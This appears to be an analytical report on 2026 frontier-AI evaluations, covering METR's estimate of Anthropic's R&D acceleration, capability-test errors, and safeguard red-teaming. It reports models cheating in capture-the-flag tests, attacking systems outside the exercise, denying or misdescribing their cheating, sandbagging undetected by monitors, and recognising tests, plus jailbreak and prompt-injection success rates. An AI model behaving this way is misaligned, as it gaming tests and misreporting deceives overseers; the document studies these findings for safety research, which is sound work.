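A company improving its models twice as fast is a better description of the danger than AI automating a junior employee's job, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but outsiders need the company's records, including those on unreleased models, to measure how fast it is improving them.

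The new threshold became relevant almost immediately. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

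The public report would have led readers to conclude that Anthropic was clearly below its threshold, although according to the private report it was too close to call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called the company's early warning threshold.

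Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed its ability to do AI research, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied. This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research project with a written report and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An outside evaluation of a single model can reveal weaknesses that the developer missed, but it cannot show how fast the developer is progressing.

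### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic itself, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

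METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since. The slope of the newer line was 1.9 times that of the older one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This would mean that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

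The estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would necessarily make the estimate of 1.9 too high.

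The pattern of the scores is also open to dispute. If a company's index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 7, progress will look almost 1.5 times as fast that year, even though the index will rise by only 15 points the next. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), another LessWrong commenter, redrew METR's chart and thought the public data fitted such a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still an acceleration but less than a doubling. dprkay accepted that METR had ruled out a jump with no acceleration afterwards.

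METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Applying the 80% to the central estimate of 1.9 attributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to AI, so Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

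The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of research could make the danger worse. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

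METR saw the internal data, and almost all of its estimates are well above one, so the finding is strong enough to reject the claim that nothing had changed. It is not precise enough to show whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where models were improving fastest. If models made less progress in research judgement, the index would overstate the overall acceleration.

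### Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's figures

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, argued on 6 November that METR's findings and the wording of the policy implied that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones.

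Anthropic acted on a forecast, which the policy allows because either an observation or an expectation is enough. This verdict therefore differs in kind from those on biology and cyber security, where the uncertainty was about whether a model was already dangerous. A forecast gives more warning, which is valuable if acceleration feeds on itself, because the pace may have increased further by the time a company has measured a doubling over several months. But it also leaves outsiders with even less to check. Anthropic published neither the forecast nor most of the data behind it, and its statement left open whether the observed pace had already doubled.

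In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

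The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 29 November). The remark may be consistent with the October report. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace, so AI could be responsible for much of the progress without speeding it up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely, or describing work done after the report. But the two statements give different impressions of how close Google is to its threshold, and there is no outside assessment like METR's to help decide between them.

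Each company also measures its pace with its own index, so Anthropic's 1.9 and Google's steady trend are hard to compare. The difference could reflect what AI is doing inside each company or just how each company measures its pace.

Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models made it hard to argue that the first Mythos model had brought a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at the released models could still have argued this. The unreleased scores also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. In 2025 AISI could test whether a model completed an hour-long task or bought time on a server without asking anyone how the developer worked. By late 2026 the most important evidence on AI research was in company records,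 which METR had seen only because Anthropic gave it access. Mowshowitz praised the company for doing so and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

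## Whether the tests measure what models can do

The direction of a test's error matters at least as much as its size. When a developer places its model below a threshold, that claim may be false if the test underestimated the model. If the test overestimated it, the model is even further below the threshold than its score indicates. The opposite is true of a firm finding of danger, such as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, which an overestimate could undermine.

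### Errors that make models look weaker

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. Without enough of it, a test measures what a model does by default. In 2025, AISI often lacked the access to train models further, limited their computing power, and did not always build a scaffold to suit the task. Its results may therefore understate what models could do for an attacker.

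AISI's researchers spent two weeks developing a scaffold that raised one leading model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points. They changed the tool the model used to type commands, added descriptions of known attack patterns to its instructions, and reorganised the software to handle longer tasks. They then compared the new scaffold with their previous best one, using the same model and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

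AISI's apprentice-level cyber scores had been rising by roughly two points a month since early 2024. At that pace, the ten-point gain from the scaffold equals about five months of progress, although AISI measured that gain on a different mix of tasks. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one used, so an attack that would have cost $100 in computing power would cost about $13.

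The gain may be slightly exaggerated. The chart's caption indicates that the researchers tuned the scaffold on a separate set of tasks, but according to the main text, the improvement was on the "development set" itself. If AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had used for tuning, some of it might not carry over to new ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats measuring gains on the tuning tasks as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest unseen until the final test.

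Outside developers built the scaffolds that added almost 40% to success rates on SWE-bench in late 2024. A test at release therefore cannot include all the help a model will eventually get, because others keep improving the software around it. More computing power has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 solved the last of AISI's longest cyber tasks when it ran with no token limit.

A model can score low for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may refuse part of a task, sometimes so subtly that the refusal looks like a poor answer. The company serving the model may run a compressed version to save money, or its software may have a bug. The network advises testers to compare a few early results with the developer's and to investigate any large difference.

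AISI avoids many refusals by getting developers to switch off their filters. In the cyber test that led to its July 2026 incident, AISI had done this and also given the agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. After some of the agents acted against real systems, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. The new controls were necessary, but a real attacker does not work under them, so the controls may make future scores slightly too low.

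How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. AISI uses its experiments partly to relate a model's abilities to the skills and resources of different malicious actors. A beginner who types questions into a chat window will get close to the default performance, while a well-funded team could spend months on a scaffold. But a simple test may not be enough even for a threshold about beginners, such as OpenAI's High threshold in biology, because one skilled person can publish a scaffold that thousands of beginners can then use.

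### Errors that make models look stronger

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then repeat a solution it could not have worked out. In their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis in which models' output overlapped word for word with SWE-bench Verified by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. They also cite a study in which reasoning models' performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions.

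The top reasoning model, without external tools, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones on a programming benchmark designed to minimise contamination. This result is hard to interpret because the problems may simply have been more difficult than those in older benchmarks.

AISI's biology, chemistry and cyber tasks are mostly private, which greatly reduces contamination. Contamination also matters less in a test of dangerous knowledge than in a test of reasoning. A model can still pass on a memorised laboratory procedure to someone who would not have found it, but memorising the solution to a hacking exercise may be no use against a system whose flaws nobody has written about. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench and was right to assemble a second set of newer flaws before relying on Astra's perfect score.

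Automatic marking causes subtler errors. A language model that marks written answers may be too generous to a fluent wrong answer or too strict with an oddly worded correct one. Suppose a marker misjudges, at random, 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that gets 20% of answers right will score 26%, and one that gets 80% right will score 74%. Random mistakes therefore raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones, which understates the progress from one to the other. The network recommends comparing automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample.

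A correct answer can also overstate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models reached correct answers through flawed logic, and a study in which AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human code and used far more memory. The answers and the code would both get full marks on a test that checks only the output. The network warns that because automatic marking is convenient, testers tend to test whatever a machine can score, even when that is a poor measure of the ability they care about.

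The tests probably overstate what models can do mostly because they are too simple, as agents' poor results at ordinary office work suggest. Bengio and colleagues point out that mathematics benchmarks have clear answers and established methods, whereas real problems often lack information and allow several reasonable approaches.

Simplified tests are useful for ruling out a danger, because a model that fails the easy version of a task will usually fail the hard one. This may not hold if the test also leaves out something that would help the model. For example, AISI's plasmid test had no human partner, and a trained biologist could have finished some of the designs that the models got nearly right.

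### Cheating

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. The term does not imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

AISI looked for cheating in its capture-the-flag tests, in which a model may attack the target but nothing else. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second language model read the full record of each attempt, including any written reasoning available, and flagged actions outside the rules. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on cases of cheating that people had already found. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for the five models, each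 over 475 attempts:

| Model | Attempts in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. It found no clear relationship between how capable models were and how often they cheated, and concluded that training methods substantially affect the behaviour. Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise and probing the software that ran the test. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model persisted, running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

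The rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not mean that scores were 8 to 14 points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. However, according to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even when testers catch every cheat, they have to decide how to count it, and counting cheats as failures can make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model could honestly solve 40 tasks out of 100, but cheats on 12. If the cheats count as failures, its score will be between 28% and 40%, depending on how many of the 12 it could have solved honestly. If they count as successes, its score will be between 40% and 52%.

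In cyber security tests, some kinds of cheating arguably deserve some credit. Real attackers do not follow rules, and a model that breaks into the machine running its test has shown a skill the test was meant to measure. But finding the answer online shows very little, because a real target has no published solution. A single score cannot reflect this difference, so testers should report what kinds of cheating they found.

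Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, though they may sometimes have really misunderstood the rules. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because they frequently cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

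### Recognising a test and underperforming on purpose

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI found in 2025 that models told to sandbag could lower their scores on dangerous tasks without doing worse on harmless ones, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automatic monitor. Even openly available models several generations behind the frontier could do this.

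To see whether models deliberately underperform without being told to, AISI used an automatic monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no written reasoning in which a model expressed an intention to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently, but AISI does not say whether those models did better or worse.

Finding no cases of a model deliberately underperforming does not rule out a low rate. If the monitor would have caught every case, and the transcripts are a fair sample, finding none in 2,700 means the true rate is probably below about one in 900. If the monitor catches only one case in ten, that limit rises to about one in 90. If a model never writes down its intention, reading its reasoning provides almost no evidence of how often it underperforms. The July 2026 results make this more plausible, because models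 often cheated without writing about it, and they could presumably underperform in the same way.

The average over all transcripts could also be misleading. If a model had a reason to hide an ability, that reason would apply mainly in tests of dangerous skills, and transcripts from those tests may be only a small part of the 2,700.

AISI also tested probes, which are small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. On small models, probes worked at every level of task difficulty, while monitors that read the text became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both did worse on a larger model using tools for a complex task. The monitors in particular were poor at telling deliberate errors from genuine ones, which are more common on hard tasks. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had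 told it to do badly.

By late 2026, at least OpenAI's newer models could often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This is most obviously a problem for alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, because a model might behave well only while it suspects a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and use. But monitoring may also be getting less dependable, because several of the properties that make it possible are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

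The effect on a capability test is less clear. A model that recognises a hacking exercise may try as hard as it otherwise would, or harder, since its developers trained it to get tasks right. Developers also train models to avoid giving dangerous help, so one that recognises a weapons test might hold back without intending to mislead the testers. Researchers had not found spontaneous sandbagging when AISI published its Trends Report, which is a reason to think that models did not deliberately lower most 2025 scores. It is a weaker reason to trust later scores, because Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies deception in AI models, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

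### A score just below the limit

Suppose a developer's policy is to rule out a dangerous capability if a model scores below 50% on a set of 100 tasks, and its new model scores 46%. The score is below the limit, but how to interpret it depends on what went wrong in the test. The assumptions in this table are invented, except for the first gain, which is about the size AISI found in cyber security.

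| Error | Assumption | Corrected score | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold | A better one would add 10 points | 56% | No |
| Strict marking | The marker rejects a fifth of correct answers | About 58% | No |
| Generous marking | The marker accepts a tenth of wrong answers | 40% | Yes |
| Contamination | A fifth of the tasks had leaked, and the model solved them all | About 33% on the other tasks | Yes |
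| Cheats counted as successes | The model cheated on 12 tasks and could not have solved any of them honestly | 34% | Yes |
| Cheats counted as failures | The model cheated on 12 tasks and could have solved half of them honestly | 52% | No |
| Deliberate underperformance | Its extent is unknown | 46% or more | Unknown |

Errors from contamination and a weak scaffold can cancel out. If contamination had inflated the score from about 33% to 46%, and a better scaffold would add 10 points, the corrected score would be about 43%, still below the limit. But a developer can rely on this only if it has measured both effects.

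A developer can allow for these errors by setting a safety margin below the limit:

highest score that rules out the capability = limit − improvement still available to users − allowance for chance

Suppose users could gain 10 points from a better scaffold and another 5 from more computing power. With only 100 tasks, the developer would also need to allow about 8 points for chance to be 95% confident that the model's true score was within the limit. The highest acceptable score would then be 50 − 10 − 5 − 8, or 27%. If a model scored 46%, the developer could not rule out the capability. Using 400 tasks would halve the allowance for chance and raise the highest acceptable score to about 31%.

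Adding the gains from scaffolds to those from extra computing power may count some of the improvement twice, since a good scaffold helps partly by wasting fewer tokens. The developer can measure the combined gain by testing both together. The developer can also reduce the margin by doing more elicitation before the test, because the margin doesn't have to cover improvements already included in the score.

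Wide margins can lead to unnecessary restrictions on some models. If scores rise by two points a month, as they did on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, a margin of 23 points would cause models to lose their "not crossed" verdict almost a year before they reach the limit. Companies already use margins in some form, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Anthropic's rule that a model must be sufficiently far below a threshold. With a number like 27%, outsiders could check whether "sufficiently far" covered the improvements that users could make.

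A margin of this kind does not protect against deliberate underperformance, because nobody knows by how much a model might be lowering its score. To check for it, the developer can train the model on correct solutions, which may bring out an ability the model was not showing, or compare its scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills. Much lower scores on the dangerous tasks would be suspicious, because models in AISI's experiments could do badly on dangerous tasks while doing as well as usual on harmless ones. AISI often lacked the access to train models further, so it had to leave the training check to the developers.

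The timing of tests also matters. In its October 2026 guidance, AISI wrote that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks were emerging earlier, while models were still in development. A developer that applies its margin only to the finished model may be too late. The models that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing at OpenAI.

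## Safeguards when dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

If a developer cannot show that its model is incapable of serious harm, it has to argue that people who would misuse the model cannot get dangerous help from it. Capability tests provide no evidence for that claim, so the developer has to test its safeguards by having people try to break them.

### The argument and its premises

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through such an argument for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one starts by accepting that the model would give meaningful help if it had no safeguards, which rules out an inability claim. It then needs four premises:

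1. The model could add seriously to the risk only by helping novices along a known route to harm.
2. The safeguards make that route so slow that few novices would finish it.
3. If the safeguards weaken, the developer will repair them or restrict access before the risk passes an agreed limit.
4. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the model.

The first premise is still partly an inability claim, because it assumes that the model could not do the harm by itself. AISI pointed out in November 2024 that arguments that rely on safeguards would usually need such a claim. The premise was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. SecureBio has since worried mainly about models helping experts, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, where safeguards against misuse by the public make no difference.

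To test the second premise, the developer hires a red team and records how long each member takes to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues add that time to the time the harmful project would have taken anyway:

chance of success after (*w* + *e*) days, with safeguards = chance of success after *w* days, without them

Here *w* is the time the work takes and *e* is the time spent evading safeguards. The reduction in risk comes from people who would give up before the extra days were over.

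*e* depends on whether the attacker has a universal jailbreak, an attack that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Suppose a project takes 60 eight-hour days and 300 requests. If evading the safeguards takes two hours for each request, it adds 75 days. If the attacker instead finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours and it works for all 300 requests, evasion adds less than one day. The developer can restore some of the delay by fixing jailbreaks as it discovers them. If each jailbreak worked for only five days of the project, the attacker would need 12, which would take 10.5 days to find at seven hours each.

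The third premise is that the developer can respond quickly enough. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. But they assumed that an attempt takes at least two weeks, and they left faster threats as an open problem. A one-month response would be far too slow for attacks like those on AISI's Zero Energy range, where the faster of the two successful models took a median of about 15 hours. This form of the argument therefore suits biology much better than cyber security.

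### AISI's tests up to late 2025

For its Trends Report, AISI worked with leading AI companies and tried to extract answers that broke the companies' own rules. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Breaking safeguards had become much harder, though. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second's took a new attack and over seven hours of work, roughly 40 times as much. AISI attributes such progress to better safety training, additional monitoring of conversations, and companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

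Two systems are too few to establish a trend. AISI did not name them, and if different companies made them, some of the fortyfold difference may reflect differences between the companies rather than change over time. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

Protection also varied within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, described a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies design some of their monitors for one category of misuse, which leaves other categories less protected. Requests about biological weapons may also be easier to block than requests about hacking because fewer people have a legitimate reason to make them. Even within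 a well-protected category, AISI sometimes got an answer to a malicious request without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably harder to misuse. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks. The scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The attacks came from a public competition to make AI agents misbehave, not from AISI's own biological tests, but the result fits AISI's explanation that robustness depends mostly on how much a company invests in its defences.

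### What expert hours mean for a novice

A specialist in breaking safeguards took seven hours to find one attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar. Clymer and colleagues rely on the same assumption. They recommend hiring skilled red-teamers and paying them well for success, so that the red-teamers' times will underestimate a typical novice's. Expert times are therefore a cautious estimate of how long a beginner working alone would need.

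They are no longer conservative once people share what they find. The expert who took 10 minutes used other people's work, and a novice might have found the same public weakness. The number of people trying also matters. If 1,000 people each have a 0.5% chance of discovering a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and that person can post it for everyone else. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

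A novice can also pay for skills they lack. The definition of a novice includes anyone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of a specialist's time would cost $1,400. The difficulty of finding a specialist willing to help would stop most novices, but a test of the model does not measure that difficulty.

However, the hours cover only the search for an attack, and the developer may then ban the account, report the user to the police or fix the weakness. AISI also cautions that its tests recorded whether a model complied, not whether its answer was correct or a novice could follow it. A novice with a perfect jailbreak would be in roughly the same position as the AI group in the laboratory trial of 153 people, which used models without classifiers. That group was no more likely than the internet group to complete the core tasks.

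### Layers, repeated attempts and the missing limit

No single safeguard is dependable, so developers combine several, a strategy known as defence in depth. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues describes training that limits what a model will do, filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring after release. If these fail, the remaining defence is society's ability to withstand or recover from harm.

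Three filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were independent. That assumption is optimistic if a company builds its filters from similar models and trains them on similar examples, because a request that gets past one is then more likely to get past the others. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attackers got through several layers with attacks designed to break each layer.

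According to the update, sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 would succeed about 97% of the time. Safeguards that stop most single attempts are therefore of little use unless the developer also stops people from trying repeatedly.

However, that rate comes from developers' own reports on prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker feeds an AI system text that makes it disregard its instructions, often by hiding the text in a web page or document that an agent reads while working for someone else. The rate does not measure how often a user could get help with a biological weapon. It also fell slightly across models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

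A more basic problem for the safeguards argument is that its third premise depends on an "agreed limit". Bengio and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often do not link a capability to its potential real-world impact, and that there were no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Without a limit, nobody can say whether seven hours is enough. A developer might reasonably accept seven hours if few people wanted to attempt an attack and most of them would fail anyway, but reject it if a single success could kill millions.

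Clymer and colleagues offer a way to calculate expected harm per year, which they describe as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The developer has to supply the number of people who would try to cause harm, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do, and those figures come mostly from asking experts. The model is still useful for finding out which assumption matters most. Companies rarely check their assumptions against events. In an OECD analysis that Bengio and colleagues cite, few of 20 organisations systematically tested whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

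### Safeguards in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards to block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cyber security, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked them. Because both were the same underlying model, Anthropic could not have justified the general release by claiming that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. At the launch, it acknowledged that models of this class posed a substantial risk of helping malicious users, but argued that its safeguards had become robust enough for general release.

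AISI tested the launch version. According to SC Media, AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend the attack to longer, multi-step tasks. A few weeks earlier, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had reported that the same red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

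| AISI's test | Type of request | Effort to break |
|---|---|---|
| First of two systems in the Trends Report | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies' talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot, spring 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
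| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Single questions on software flaws | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Longer attacks with several steps | About 2 days |

These tests used different definitions of success, so the times are only roughly comparable. They suggest that by 2026 the leading companies protected their models against hacking requests about as well as they had protected their best models against biological requests a year earlier, but they are not evidence that the fortyfold rise continued.

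Amazon researchers also found a jailbreak in Fable 5 shortly after its release. CybersecAsia reports that the US Commerce Department responded with export controls, which led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's explanation that the government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals and that it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Anthropic also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which it described as narrow and not universal.

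Anthropic later restored access with a new classifier that, it said, blocked the exploit in over 99% of cases. It also set a wider safety margin, so a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly harmless to get through. Anthropic accepts that this blocks some legitimate work, including network defense.

Part of the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should withdraw a model. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. The first factor depends on what tools exist at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been severe, but one that revealed it today would score zero because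 every scanner can already detect it.

The scale would let companies and governments discuss the same incident in the same terms, but it also makes safety claims easier to misread. For example, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level, for the later Fable 5.1. This does not rule out that someone had found one at the level below.

A July test of four leading models under identical conditions gave more encouraging results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to make each model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far more cheaply, and the costs differed by a factor of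 more than 100.

AISI had broken Fable 5 only weeks before, so FAR.AI's result cannot mean the model was unbreakable. AISI's specialists may have devised an attack that FAR.AI did not try, or Anthropic may have strengthened the classifiers between the two tests. The $14,000 is also less than half the $30,000 threshold below which Clymer and colleagues still count someone as a novice.

Automation may soon make expert hours a poor measure of the effort attackers and developers put into finding jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such software needs computing power more than expertise. Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6.

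### How much protection this amounts to

The UK government was optimistic when it launched the Trends Report, saying that "huge strides" were being made. There is a good case for this view. The time needed to break the best systems rose from minutes to hours within months, and it depends on investment, so companies can raise it further by investing more. AISI tells companies what it finds, so they can fix the weaknesses behind successful attacks. A novice who has to invent a new jailbreak, avoid a ban and start again after each fix will often give up.

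Pessimists can point out that AISI got past the safeguards every time. An attacker may need only one attack that works for a few weeks, so a company has to stop nearly all attacks for as long as its model is available. They can also argue that defences vary so much between companies that the best results describe only a small part of the market. An attacker will choose whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to break, so excellent safeguards on Fable 5 achieve little if jailbreaking another model takes much less effort and provides the same help.

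Both describe the evidence accurately but apply different standards. The safeguards hinder casual misuse and beginners acting alone. Nobody has shown that they would stop a skilled or well-funded attacker, or a beginner who obtained someone else's jailbreak. In biology, the remaining practical difficulties give the developer time to respond, so imperfect safeguards can still reduce the risk considerably. In cyber security, the model can do most of the work itself within hours, so a leak lasting just as long could do far more damage.

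### Time to adapt

AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and some will not protect their models well. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", which begins when defenders know about a capability or can anticipate it and ends when malicious people can use it in practice. During this time, companies can repair software, governments can pass rules, and defenders can use the same capability.

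This makes the argument for safeguards more modest and more plausible, since a safeguard that will eventually fail may still last long enough. But the buffer helps only if defenders use it, and the time they need varies widely. An organisation can install a security update in a day, but building the capacity to make vaccines takes years.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long the delay can last. Users can cheaply remove trained-in refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot fix or recall copies already downloaded. "Unlearning", a proposed remedy, tries to make a model lose harmful knowledge and resist attempts to restore it, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed it by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing harmful material from the training data beforehand looks more promising, though AISI's work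 on protein models suggests that further training may undo that too.

However good the safeguards on closed models become, defenders' buffer can last little longer than the time an open-weight model takes to catch up, plus any warning they had before the closed model came out. In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag in cyber security at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A lag of that length, counted from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, would have ended between August and November, although AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a large jump.

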